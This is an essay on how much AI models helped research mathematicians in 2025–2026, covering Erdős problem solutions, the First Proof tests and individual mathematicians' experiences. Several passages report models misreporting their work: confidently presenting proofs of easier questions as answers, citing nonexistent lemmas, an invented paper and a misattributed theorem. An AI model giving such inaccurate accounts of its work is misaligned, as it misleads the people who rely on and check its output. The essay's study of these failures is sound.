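In December 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, began giving GPT-5.2 batches of Erdős problems. They found that the model made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make each problem seem easier than it was. A speaker at the March event described the same behaviour: a model would look up the problem, find that it was open and not attempt it. Working around this takes a skill that Hamkins had said he might lack, but it does not give the model any mathematical ideas.

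On Christmas morning Barreto announced that a model had solved problem 333. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. On 4 January, while news sites were reporting Hamkins's remarks, Barreto announced a proof for problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) explains the proof and records how it came about.

The problem is how large k = a + b − n can be if a! × b! divides n! × k!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. For example, if a = 5, b = 3 and n = 6, then k = 2, and 5! × 3! = 720 divides 6! × 2! = 1,440. The new theorem is that k can be about as large as any chosen multiple of log n, for infinitely many n, even when a and b must both stay well below n.

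1. Let n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. The condition then says that C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m), where C(r, s) is the number of ways to choose s things from r.
2. Take one prime p at a time. By a theorem of Kummer's, the number of times p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when one adds m to itself in base p. If m = 3 and p = 2, the sum is 11 + 11 in binary, which has two carries, and C(6, 3) = 20 is divisible by 2 exactly twice.
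3. A large digit forces a carry, and most numbers m have plenty of large digits, so p usually divides C(2m, m) many times.
4. This can still be too few if one of the numbers m + 1, …, m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of p, but that is rare.
5. For large M, the values of m between M and 2M that fail for any prime up to 2k are too few to fill the whole range. Larger primes never cause a failure, so some m works for every prime.

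Barreto chose the problem, GPT-5.2 Pro wrote an informal argument, and Harmonic's system Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof. People made one important contribution, which was to clarify the problem. Its wording on Bloom's site was vague, and the first proof settled only one reading. Members of the site's forum agreed on the reading Erdős had probably intended, and Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version. The model answered that it could be, and Aristotle produced a Lean proof on 6 January. Some people thought a human observation had gone into the second attempt, but Barreto said this was a misunderstanding. Tao described the problem as solved "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on the first attempt.

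A result is autonomous here if people supplied the question but no mathematical ideas. The solution to Problem 728 qualifies, though the forum had to work out what the question was. KoishiChan, a forum member who had often found earlier solutions to problems credited to AI, found none this time. But the method was not very new, because Carl Pomerance had used carries in much the same way in a 2015 paper on the same binomial coefficients. When forum members asked him about the proof, he replied that a modification of his own argument should give a similar result, and he soon wrote it up. GPT-5.2 Pro had therefore produced a proof fairly close to published work, without a mathematician to guide it.

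AI systems solved two related problems, 729 and 401, on 10 and 11 January, using modifications of the same argument. According to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems*, 15 problems had moved from open to solved since Christmas, and AI was credited in 11 of the solutions. Tao counted eight problems on which AI had made meaningful progress by itself and six where it had found earlier research and built on it. The software engineer Neel Somani pasted one problem into ChatGPT and had a full solution 15 minutes later. The model had found a 2013 MathOverflow post in which Noam Elkies of Harvard solved a similar problem, though its own proof differed from his in important ways. The case partly resembles Fridman's joke that Hamkins was talking to himself, because the model drew on a mathematician's answer, but here the user hadn't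 written that answer.

### Liam Price and the primitive sets

In a primitive set of whole numbers, no member divides another. The set {2, 5, 9, 21} is primitive, and so is the set of all primes. Erdős measured such a set by adding up 1/(a log a) over its members a. The total is about 0.91 for the four numbers above and about 1.64 for the primes. Problem 1196 concerns primitive sets with no member smaller than x. The question is whether the total for such a set is always less than 1 plus an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows.

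Mathematicians had tried to prove this for some 60 years. In the spring of 2026, Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of the problem. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that the model found a correct proof less than a page long. Earlier attempts had begun by translating the problem into probability theory. The model kept to the original formulation, though Tao told Nature that its proof still implicitly linked whole numbers with probability. Jared Lichtman of Stanford University called it a "Book Proof", after Erdős's notion of a book in which God keeps the most elegant proofs. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who had thought little of the earlier AI solutions, found this one "reasonably interesting".

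Price says that he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets, so he can hardly have supplied the idea for this one. His usual method is to give a model's answer to a fresh session of the chatbot, ask it to check the work, and repeat until the solution looks sound. This can take a lot of interaction, but he doesn't need to understand the proof. Barreto helped him find mathematicians to check the results, and the two co-wrote a paper on problem 1196 with Tao, Lichtman and others. The experts improved and extended the argument after the model had found the proof. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes an AI system that later turned the part on that problem into 3,988 lines of Lean, with 44 lemmas and theorems.

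### Counting unit distances

OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that one of its internal models had disproved a much more famous conjecture. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He later offered $500 for a proof or disproof of the answer he expected.

Devlin starts *AI solves an 80 year-old Erdős problem* with nine points. Placed one unit apart along a line, they give 8 pairs at that distance. In a 3-by-3 grid with the same spacing, they give 12, two in each row and two in each column.

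A grid can have more pairs of points exactly one unit apart if neighbouring points are closer together than that. A 5-by-5 grid has 40 pairs of neighbours, four in each of the five rows and five columns, but 48 pairs that are a knight's move apart, two steps in one direction and one in the other. Every 2-by-3 block of points contains two such pairs, and the grid has 12 of these blocks lying flat and 12 standing upright. The points in each pair are √5 steps apart, so shrinking the grid by a factor of √5 puts them exactly one unit apart.

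The gains are larger on larger grids. A 16-by-16 grid has 480 pairs of neighbours, but a reader of the newsletter Understanding AI counted 976 pairs at distance 5. Distance 5 gives more pairs because 25 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², so each point can be paired with others in more directions.

Erdős got about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, for some constant c, by choosing the distance well. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. This would mean that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1 + δ) once n is large enough. OpenAI's model proved that for some fixed δ above zero, there are arrangements with more than n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many n. Sawin (2026) soon showed in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* that δ can be slightly more than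 0.014. The best proven upper limit, about n^(4/3) pairs, dates from 1984.

### What the model built

A point on Erdős's grid can be written as a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. In this number system, the prime 5 splits into two factors, (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has length 1. This corresponds to the 3-4-5 triangle that did so well on the 16-by-16 grid. Erdős kept this number system and used more and more primes that split, whereas the model kept a fixed collection of primes and used bigger and bigger number systems.

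1. The whole numbers of such a system form a grid in a space of 2d dimensions, and d can be as large as one likes. Each grid point has a "shadow" in the ordinary plane.
2. As d grows, the fixed primes split into more and more factors. Ratios like the one above then give a rapidly growing supply of steps whose shadows have length exactly 1. The model chose number systems in which these steps also stay short in the full space.
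3. Take all the grid points in a bounded region. From any point that isn't near the edge, each of these steps leads to another point of the region, and the two shadows are one unit apart.
4. If the region has at most A^d points and at least B^d pairs of this type, with B larger than A, the number of pairs is at least the number of points raised to the power log B / log A. That power is above 1 and stays the same as d grows.

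Keeping B above A is difficult because bigger number systems usually have properties that cancel the gain. The model solved this with infinite towers of number systems that Golod and Shafarevich constructed in the 1960s, in which the harmful quantities grow slowly enough for B to stay above A.

### Who had the idea

OpenAI (2026) reports that it ran the model, which is general-purpose and had no special training for mathematics, on a collection of Erdős problems. Sawin says that Lijie Chen ran it and that Sellke and Sawhney, the two mathematicians responsible for the October literature searches, checked the proof. Nine outside mathematicians then published a simplified proof and their own comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They report that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and that people then used Codex,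 another OpenAI tool, to improve the exposition.

OpenAI also published an abridged version of the model's working, which partly shows how the idea arose. The number theorist Arul Shankar, one of the nine, observed that most of it went into looking for a counterexample. The model quickly tried a wide range of constructions, and once it reached the crucial idea, it worked out the proof methodically. OpenAI chose what to leave out, but Hamkins's remark about his colleagues lacked this type of evidence.

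Most of the proof's ingredients were already in the literature. Besides the Golod–Shafarevich towers, it uses a counting argument similar to one by Ellenberg and Venkatesh, and a method Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had published for controlling how primes split. The new step was to combine them and let the number systems grow. Will Sawin explains that people were unlikely to try this because the most natural generalisation of Erdős's grid gives the same bound as the original for every fixed number system, so nothing suggests that changing the system would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample along these lines and had thought of letting the systems grow, but found the prospect "very scary".

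Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, proposed measuring how much of an idea a proof contains by the shortest list of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. Here the list might begin with "look for a counterexample", then suggest generalising Erdős's grid, and then using number systems of increasing size. Gowers thought this list would be fairly short, and that Guth and Katz's proof of a related Erdős conjecture would need a much longer one. For claim 5 to hold, a person would have had to give the model these hints, and nobody gave it any of them. Gowers had never considered trying to disprove the conjecture.

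Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the same experts could have found a counterexample if someone had brought them together to look for one, but she added that nobody would have had a reason to do so without the model's proof. Her account makes the achievement less mysterious, but it doesn't credit anyone else with the idea. Wood, who had just helped to confirm a correct proof, also warned that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one. Hamkins has given a similar warning.

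### Successes without the failures

A list of solved problems doesn't show how often the models fail. Tao said in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, "Successes are announced and failures are not." *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, lists his other reservations: companies often leave out how many attempts they made and what these cost, outsiders can't tell how much guidance people gave, and part of a solution may already exist in the literature. OpenAI's announcement of the unit distance result, for example, leaves out how many other problems the model attempted.

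Some studies do give a success rate. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported running Gemini on 700 problems marked as open. It solved four and found existing solutions to nine more. *LeanMarathon* adds that only 13 (6.5%) of the 200 candidate solutions the team had graded were "meaningfully correct". Claim 2, that the models' arguments are typically wrong, therefore held for this study even though it produced new theorems. In May another DeepMind team reported that its best agent had resolved 9 of 353 problems, for a few hundred dollars each. Adamczewski and Bloom found that these nine were formal statements from only seven numbered problems, and that four of the seven were unambiguously solved.

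Their own test was stricter. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solutions would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each of five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and no human guidance, and had to produce a proof or disproof that Lean accepted. GPT-6 Astra resolved two and the other four resolved none. One of the two concerned infinite graphs, a topic closer to Hamkins's field than most Erdős problems are. With further attempts and larger budgets, Astra's total rose to five, at a cost of more than $220,000. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month.

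These rates help reconcile Hamkins's experience with the successes. If a model solves 9 of 353 open problems, someone who tries it on ten of similar difficulty has about a 77% chance of solving none. Barreto and Price tried problems in batches, and the companies tried hundreds. A mathematician usually cares about a few particular questions and can't swap them for others that are easier for the model.

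### How much of the suspicion survives

The October episode fits the suspicion that people had supplied the ideas, although those people weren't the users. Problem 728 fits it only partly. The forum clarified the question and the proof was close to Pomerance's published method, but Barreto contributed no mathematics. Problem 728 is also the fairest comparison with what Hamkins could have used, since GPT-5.2 Pro had been on sale for less than a month. Price's result and the unit distance disproof contradict claim 5 outright. Price couldn't have supplied the idea for his result, and outside experts became involved in the unit distance disproof only after the model had produced its proof.

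One could defend the weaker claim that the ideas came from mathematicians whose work was in the training data. This is largely true of the tools used on the unit distance problem, and Victor Wang, another of the nine, asked whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had expected an AI company to profit from their papers. But mathematicians also build proofs from other people's theorems, and they get credit for seeing that the theorems fit together. Hamkins's suspicion may still be right about the colleagues he had in mind. They are experts working on their own research, and when they explain a problem at length in a conversation, they can reveal far more than the bare statement that Price typed in.

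## First Proof, a test on ten unpublished research lemmas

Mathematicians more often work on lemmas for their own papers than on Erdős problems, and nobody else has ever asked whether those lemmas are true. On 5 February 2026 eleven mathematicians published ten such questions, which they had already answered privately, and invited anyone to try them with AI. They called the test First Proof, after the baker's term for dough's first rise.

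First Proof is the closest thing to a controlled test of claim 1, that the models were no help, and claim 2, that their arguments were typically wrong. The organisers tried the questions on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. Both had been on sale since December, so the results show roughly what Hamkins could have got from the best public models when his interview came out.

### Ten questions with hidden answers

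In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explain that a fair test needs questions that arose in someone's own research and whose answers have never been posted online. Otherwise a model may retrieve an existing proof instead of producing its own, as GPT-5 did with the Erdős problems in October 2025. No organiser contributed more than one question, and every question had a proof of about five pages or less. The fields ranged from algebraic topology to numerical linear algebra, but did not include set theory.

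The organisers tried about twenty candidate questions on AI models before choosing ten. They kept a question only if a model could restate it in its own words and had not found an existing answer they didn't know about. They switched off the option to share these chats for training, though Google still kept them for three days and OpenAI for thirty. They then posted their answers online in encrypted form and promised to release them on 13 February, which gave participants a little over a week.

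Participants could use any model and let it search the web, but the project's website ruled out human input "for any mathematical idea or content", including help in finding the core of a problem. The organisers asked for complete transcripts but did not enforce the rule.

### Spielman's question about light sets

Question 6 came from Daniel Spielman of Yale and concerns graphs, which are networks of points with lines joining some of them. If every point is given a number, each line has a value equal to the square of the difference between the numbers at its two ends. A set S of points is ε-light if, whatever the numbers are, the values of the lines joining two points of S add up to at most a fraction ε of the total for all lines. Spielman asked whether there is a constant c above zero such that every graph with n points has an ε-light set of at least cεn points, for every ε between 0 and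 1.

A simple graph shows that c can't be more than 1/2:

1. Take n points and join them in separate pairs, so that there are n/2 lines. Let ε be less than 1.
2. Suppose S contains both points of some pair. Put 1 on one of them and 0 on every other point in the graph.
3. Only the line between those two points has a cost, and it lies inside S. The sum for S equals the total, so S is not ε-light.
4. An ε-light set therefore has at most one point from each pair, or n/2 points altogether.
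5. So cεn is at most n/2 for every ε below 1, which is possible only if c is at most 1/2.

The hard part is finding a large light set in every graph. Gemini offered a proof that a suitable c exists, but after some correct statements it was very vague about how to finish, and Spielman thought it unlikely that anyone could turn the approach into a proof. GPT-5.2 Pro replied that it couldn't answer the question and gave a correct argument that c is at most 1/2. For the mathematician reading the replies, this admission was more useful than Gemini's claim. Google DeepMind's system later returned nothing on this question, while an unreleased OpenAI model produced a proof that the company considers probably correct.

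### Two right answers from the public models

The organisers ran the two public models on 4 and 5 February, with one prompt that allowed web searches and another that discouraged them. They did not reply to the answers or ask for corrections. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the models produced confident proofs for all ten questions, but only those for questions 9 and 10 were correct.

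In several of the failures, the models answered an easier question. Lauren Williams of Harvard had asked for a random process that settles into a certain pattern of probabilities, and had ruled out processes defined by the formula for that pattern. The models' best attempt used a standard recipe that defines the process by that formula and works for any pattern. Paul Nelson had asked for one object that works in every case, but some attempts used a different object for each case. Only some of these attempts included a note that they solved a weaker problem.

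Other answers relied on sources that could not support them. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, had put a very short sketch of his proof on his home page, so his question was less secret than intended. GPT-5.2 Pro found the sketch and cited it as a detailed proof. In other attempts, the model reasoned correctly from a false premise to a false conclusion. Answers to Andrew Blumberg's question cited lemmas that didn't exist and, in one case, an invented paper. Even so, he said in Columbia News' *Could AI Supplant a Mathematician?* (2026) that he would have considered such answers "a good start" from a graduate student.

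The correct answer to question 10 was better than the organisers' own. Tamara Kolda had asked for an efficient way to do a large calculation, and the model's method needed fewer steps than hers. It used an idea that she found obvious in hindsight but had not seen. She searched for the idea and found it in a paper that the model had not cited. Kolda plans to borrow from the model's solution, so models of GPT-5.2 Pro's generation helped at least one mathematician with her own research. But Blumberg observed that the models succeeded on the questions closest to published work, and Scientific American reported that a proof nearly identical to the one for question 9 already existed.

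Claim 2 held up well in this test, in which the models answered two of the ten questions correctly. Claim 1 held up less well as a general statement, because Kolda's experience differed from Hamkins's even though most of the models' answers were wrong. The organisers reported the models' failures as well as their successes. Tao has complained that such failures usually go unannounced.

### Why the companies' total was six, seven or eight

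During the week, amateurs and professionals built systems in which several public models checked one another's work. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that these systems solved only one problem beyond the organisers' two. OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved considerably more.

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes attempts at all ten problems by an internal model that was still in training. The company at first thought six of the proofs were probably correct, then withdrew the one for problem 2, leaving problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that looked promising, and asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts commented. For some problems they picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that this was not a properly controlled evaluation,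 and some of the help is hard to reconcile with the rule against human input.

Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which runs on Gemini 3 Deep Think, writes a proof, checks it and revises it. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, report that it solved problems 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10 with no human intervention in the proofs. They pasted in the questions unchanged and didn't ask for clarification afterwards. Shmuel Weinberger, the organiser who contributed problem 7, had included it as an open problem in a 2023 book.

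Aletheia solved six problems and OpenAI solved five. Three of these were the same, so together the companies solved eight, all but problems 1 and 3. The total drops to seven without Aletheia's proof of problem 8. Five of the seven experts DeepMind consulted accepted that proof, and the other two found it incomplete. None reported an error, but they disagreed about how much detail a publishable proof needs.

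The six also came from two versions of Aletheia, with people choosing between their answers to each problem. Each version offered six proofs. Experts accepted four from one version and five from the other, so three of the twelve failed. On the remaining four problems, both versions gave up or ran out of time. Feng and colleagues designed the system to do this because they thought many mathematicians would accept fewer solutions if those solutions were more reliable.

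All these counts depend heavily on the companies' own checks. DeepMind consulted at least two academic mathematicians about each problem, some of whom were partly affiliated with Google, and OpenAI relied on experts' feedback and public discussion. The organisers commented on the answers they obtained from public models but did not formally grade anyone's entry.

### How a model can be useful and mostly wrong

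Daniel Litt, who had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from public models, was impressed by the companies' results. He put the combined total of correct solutions at perhaps eight, but told Scientific American that the models had "also produced thousands and thousands of pages of garbage." A model might overstate a theorem it cited, or make its crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, found the proofs hard to check because they contained errors that no person who knew the vocabulary would make.

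The test also prompted Litt to write an essay, *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, about an imaginary library that holds every possible proof. Mathematicians there could never prove anything new, but Litt thinks they would be thrilled and start reading at once, because their job is to understand. A real mathematician reading AI-generated proofs must also check which ones are correct.

Whether that job is worth doing depends on how long it takes. Suppose a mathematician needs ten lemmas, each of which would take 20 hours to prove without help. A model proves two of them correctly, and checking a proof takes the same time whether it is right or wrong.

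| Proofs offered | Correct | Hours to check each | Total hours checking | Hours of proving saved | Net hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 40 | 20 |

The model saves ten hours if each proof takes three hours to check, even though 80% of its proofs are wrong, but it wastes ten hours if each check takes five. If it gives no answer on six of the lemmas it can't prove, it saves 20 hours even with five-hour checks, although it proves no more lemmas than before.

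The table assumes that the mathematician catches every error, and so does the simple formula pS − C (success rate times hours saved, minus hours of checking). If m is the chance of missing the fault in a wrong proof, and L the hours lost by building on it, the average saving per lemma becomes

pS − C − (1 − p)mL.

With three-hour checks and no missed errors, the average saving is 0.2 × 20 − 3, or one hour. If the mathematician misses one fault in twenty and each missed fault wastes 40 hours, the last term is 0.8 × 0.05 × 40, or 1.6 hours. The saving becomes an average loss of 36 minutes, so a few well-hidden errors can matter more than many obvious ones.

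Someone who posts an AI proof for others to assess may spend a few minutes on it and get credit if it is right, while specialists spend hours checking it. Litt warned that mathematics had not begun to adapt to this.

### The second round, with thirty referees

For the next round, the organisers ran every system themselves. They accepted only public models, or software built around them, and gave each system one attempt of up to 24 hours at ten new problems. Thirty specialists refereed the proofs without knowing which system had written each one. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues published the results on 10 June in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026).

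| System | Passed | Needed major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Technical errors at OpenAI kept ProofCouncil from answering problem 6, which the organisers think it would probably have solved. Momus was the only system built on a Gemini model, and its developers reported faults that corrupted its run. Across all four systems, 17 of the 39 proofs passed, and at least one system solved seven of the ten problems.

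Problem 1 came from computability theory, a branch of logic, and so was closer to Hamkins's field than anything in the first round. The task was to find a structure whose symmetries can all be calculated by a computer, but cannot all be defined in a certain simple way using a single finite set of reference points. Theodore Slaman and Dariusz Kalociński had taken several days to find an example. Three of the four systems found one, while Momus tried to prove that none exists. The referees complained that two of the successful proofs did not cite closely related work by Dan Turetsky. One referee thought that an expert who knew this literature well could have solved the problem in a few hours.

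ProofCouncil's answer to problem 5 was more original. The problem is whether a quantity described by a particular equation, under constant random disturbance, can settle into more than one long-run pattern. Three mathematicians had spent four to five weeks proving that it can't. ProofCouncil proved this in a different way and established a stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated its proof essentially flawless.

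ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof of the same result, but at the decisive point it cited a theorem as covering every starting condition, when the theorem covers only almost every one. On problem 4, it cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem. Both are the kind of wrong argument Hamkins described, and specialists had to read them closely to reject them.

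The June round also gives a rough idea of how long checking takes. Each proof went to two or three referees, so the thirty referees wrote about three or four reports each, mostly at a two-day meeting. That is about half to three-quarters of a day per report. For a lemma that would take four days to prove, a model would need to be right only about one time in five to be worth asking, if the reader never missed an error. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was right half the time. But problem 7 had taken its authors only three or four hours to settle, so checking a model's answer could have taken them just as long. The referees also had known solutions to compare the proofs with, which a mathematician with an open lemma would not have.

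The success rates are only a rough guide to what a mathematician could expect, because of how the organisers chose the problems. They first gave several models up to 30 minutes on each problem, and none solved any of the final ten, so the test left out lemmas that a model could prove quickly. The organisers also excluded problems whose human proofs ran to more than eight pages, which probably made the test easier than much of research.

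### The third round, in October

By October, public models could solve most of a new set of ten problems, this time with human proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, asked once about each problem, solved seven for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, now built mainly around Astra, solved nine for $1,888. Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system. The rise from two in February to five in June and seven in October doesn't measure progress exactly, because the problems were different each time. But easier problems alone can't explain so large a rise when the permitted proofs were getting longer.

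Thirty referees again judged the proofs without knowing their source. The organisers had also begun deducting points for wrong answers, so submitting nothing scored better than submitting a wrong proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the other scores. Siege, an Anthropic system that uses Claude Opus 5.5, submitted only five proofs, three of which were correct. MerLean, built on Astra and another OpenAI model, solved four, fewer than Astra solved alone.

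Even correct proofs were often unpleasant to read. The referees found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions, and about a third of ProofCouncil's answers got negative marks for exposition. These faults slow down checking even when the mathematics is right. But seven of Astra's ten arguments were correct, so claim 2 no longer described the best public model on lemmas of this type.

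Humanize is a system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download and run. All of Humanize's submissions contained major errors, and they cost about $2,000 in total. The referees judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was on sale when Hamkins gave his opinion. A mathematician who tried only Humanize in October 2026 could have made the same complaint about wrong arguments that Hamkins made ten months earlier.

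## Mathematicians who recorded how useful the models were to them

Claim 1, that the models were no help, is about one mathematician's own work. First Proof can't test it directly, because the organisers chose the lemmas. Several other mathematicians have recorded how useful the models were in their own research. Those who disagree with Hamkins may have used later models, worked in other fields, asked different kinds of questions, used the models more skilfully, or counted different things as help.

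Aaron Pixton, an algebraic geometer at the University of Michigan, twice wrote an assessment of how useful AI models were to him, first four months before Hamkins's interview came out and again eight months after.

### Code and references, but not proofs

By the summer of 2025 Pixton had been experimenting with language models for three years. In *Large Language Models in Math*, Pixton (2025) reported that they helped him write code, find papers and prepare LaTeX documents, but didn't help him prove things, read papers or learn mathematics. He thought the difference was how easily he could check the output. He could run a program on small cases he had already worked out by hand, and he could see at a glance whether a diagram was right.

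In one case, his work suggested that every connected network should have a natural space of polynomials whose dimension equals the network's number of spanning trees. (A spanning tree is a set of the network's lines that connects all its points without closing a loop. A triangle has three.) Searching by keyword was little use because he didn't know what such a space was called. A model suggested a few papers, and they contained exactly what he wanted. He still had to read them himself, because the models' summaries often got details wrong.

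In a human proof he could usually see the few places where a mistake was likely, but in a model's proof a mistake could be in any line. One model split a problem into odd and even values of n, and in the even case wrote "Since n/2 is odd". That is false when n is a multiple of 4, so the argument missed those cases. In conversations on subjects he knew well, the model's first answer was mostly right, but after a follow-up question or two it confused definitions and confidently made false claims.

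This is close to what Hamkins said about arguments, and it comes from an experienced user writing only months before the interview. But the models did help Pixton with three other parts of his work, and Hamkins didn't mention using them for any of those.

### The same tasks a year later

Pixton's *Large Language Models in Math* (2026) goes over the same ground in August 2026.

| Task | August 2025 | August 2026 |
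|---|---|---|
| Writing code for examples | Helpful | Helpful, from a description in plain language |
| Finding papers | Helpful as a starting point | Much the same |
| LaTeX | Helpful for diagrams and notes | Helpful for whole sets of slides too |
| Explaining papers and topics | Unhelpful | Still poor |
| Finding errors | Not useful on papers | Good at checking his own statements |
| Proving | Not close to useful | Not particularly useful, apart from a rare observation |

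The main change is in finding errors. In 2025 he thought it would be surprising if programs that made so many mistakes could find mistakes in people's work. By 2026 he was giving models statements that had come up in his thinking and asking whether he had missed something simple. One was that any convex polytope (a solid with flat faces, in any number of dimensions) can be cut into the simplest such shapes without adding new corners, as a diagonal cuts a square into two triangles. He strongly suspected that this had a standard proof, which he had forgotten.

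He has to write out the question in full, and a serious answer can take up to three hours, so he tends to ask when he is about to take a break. Writing out the question often clears up his confusion before he sends it. He can see at a glance whether the reply contains a counterexample or a short standard proof. He wanted the model to check his work, so if it replies with a long argument that he has to check himself, he may not bother. His experience still fits the rule he stated in 2025, that models help most where the output is easy to verify.

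The one proof attempt he describes in detail shows why. He asked a model to prove a statement using an approach he suggested, and it produced a four-step proof. The first step contained a small observation he hadn't made, but the other three relied on plausible lemmas with sketchy or incorrect justifications. He spent a few days trying to understand these lemmas and get the model to repair them, then gave up and found a better argument himself. He concluded that he should have kept the observation and ignored the rest. Like Hamkins, he couldn't get a sound argument from the model by pointing out problems, though he doesn't say the model insisted it was right.

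Overall, Pixton doubts that the models speed up his research by more than about 15%. The main bottleneck is his own understanding, which depends on how long he has spent thinking about a subject alone or discussing it with other mathematicians. A simple formula shows how much this matters. If the tasks that a model speeds up take a share f of someone's working time, and it makes them s times faster, the work as a whole goes

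1/(1 − f + f/s)

times as fast. If coding, searching and formatting take 13% of the time, a model that did all three instantly would speed up the whole by only 15%. Larger gains would have to come from understanding. He thinks 2026 was the year in which some conversations with models began to do his understanding more good than harm, but the effect was still small.

A year of rapid progress in AI therefore changed his working life much less than the headlines might suggest. He counts the unit distance disproof among his favourite AI results, but notes that the models have a low success rate on problems that seem hard. His view of the models' proofs may have quickly become outdated, because GPT-6 Astra, which solved seven of ten First Proof lemmas that October, was still an internal OpenAI model at the start of August.

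### Two hours on Nathanson's problems

Gowers (2026) describes a far more productive encounter in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*. Around the end of April, he gave the model open problems from a paper by Mel Nathanson about adding sets of whole numbers.

For a set A of k whole numbers, A + A is the set of all sums of two members, including a member added to itself. A set of three numbers can give five sums, as {0, 1, 2} does (0 to 4), or six, as {0, 1, 3} does (0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6). Nathanson had shown that every possible number of sums can come from a set whose members are all smaller than 2ᵏ, and asked whether the members could be smaller still. After 17 minutes and 5 seconds, the model found a construction in which the largest member grows only like k². For k = 20, 2ᵏ is over a million and k² is 400.

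No construction can do much better:

1. If all members of A lie between 0 and N, all the sums lie between 0 and 2N, so there are at most 2N + 1 of them.
2. The largest possible number of sums is k(k + 1)/2, and some set must reach it.
3. Therefore N must be at least about k²/4.

Nathanson's method in effect used powers of 2, which are convenient because different pairs of them always have different sums. The model used a known type of set with the same property and much smaller members. Gowers checked this argument himself.

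He then asked about sums of h members instead of two, though he expected little. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had worked out which numbers of sums are possible when k is large, using sets whose members grow exponentially with k. The model's first attempt took 16 minutes and 41 seconds and gave a modest improvement. Encouraged to go further, it reduced the exponential growth to a fixed power of k for each h. It spent just under two hours on the general problem, including about 80 minutes writing two preprints.

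Rajagopal's sets included sequences such as 1, 4, 16, 64, in which each number is four times the one before. When 0 is also in the set, each step in the sequence makes two sums equal, as in 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 + 0 + 0 + 0. He needed a controlled number of these coincidences, but the numbers in such sequences soon become enormous. The model instead started with fairly small numbers whose short sums have no coincidences, and put 4u in the set alongside each number u. This gives one coincidence for each u, about half as many as in Rajagopal's sequence, and keeps the numbers fairly small.

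Gowers sent the result to Nathanson, who forwarded it to Rajagopal. Rajagopal judged it almost certainly correct, both line by line and in its ideas. He thought the first improvement was routine but called the second idea original, and said he would have been proud to find it after a week or two. Gowers thought the result would make a reasonable chapter of a doctoral thesis, though it relied heavily on Rajagopal's work.

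Gowers says he made no mathematical contribution and did nothing clever with the prompts. But Rajagopal, through Gowers, asked the model whether small numbers could imitate his sequences. He had no idea whether this was possible, but his question identified which part of his proof to replace. By Gowers's own measure of ideas, that counts as a hint. The case is therefore weaker evidence against claim 5, that the ideas come from the mathematicians, than Price's solution, which needed no hint. Rajagopal was also unusually well qualified to check the answer, having spent a summer on the subject, whereas Hamkins would have had to judge such an answer himself.

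### Problems that reward searching

Gowers warned that his experience might not carry over to other fields. In combinatorics, people usually start from a question and work back from it. In other fields, they may start from a circle of ideas and see where it leads, so they have to judge which observations are interesting, and he didn't know how good models would be at that. Pixton's experience gives some evidence on this. Many of his problems ask for a good formula or a useful description of some object, and he finds that models have more trouble with these than with a statement to prove or disprove. Hamkins's playful curiosity also sounds more like exploring a circle of ideas than working back from a question.

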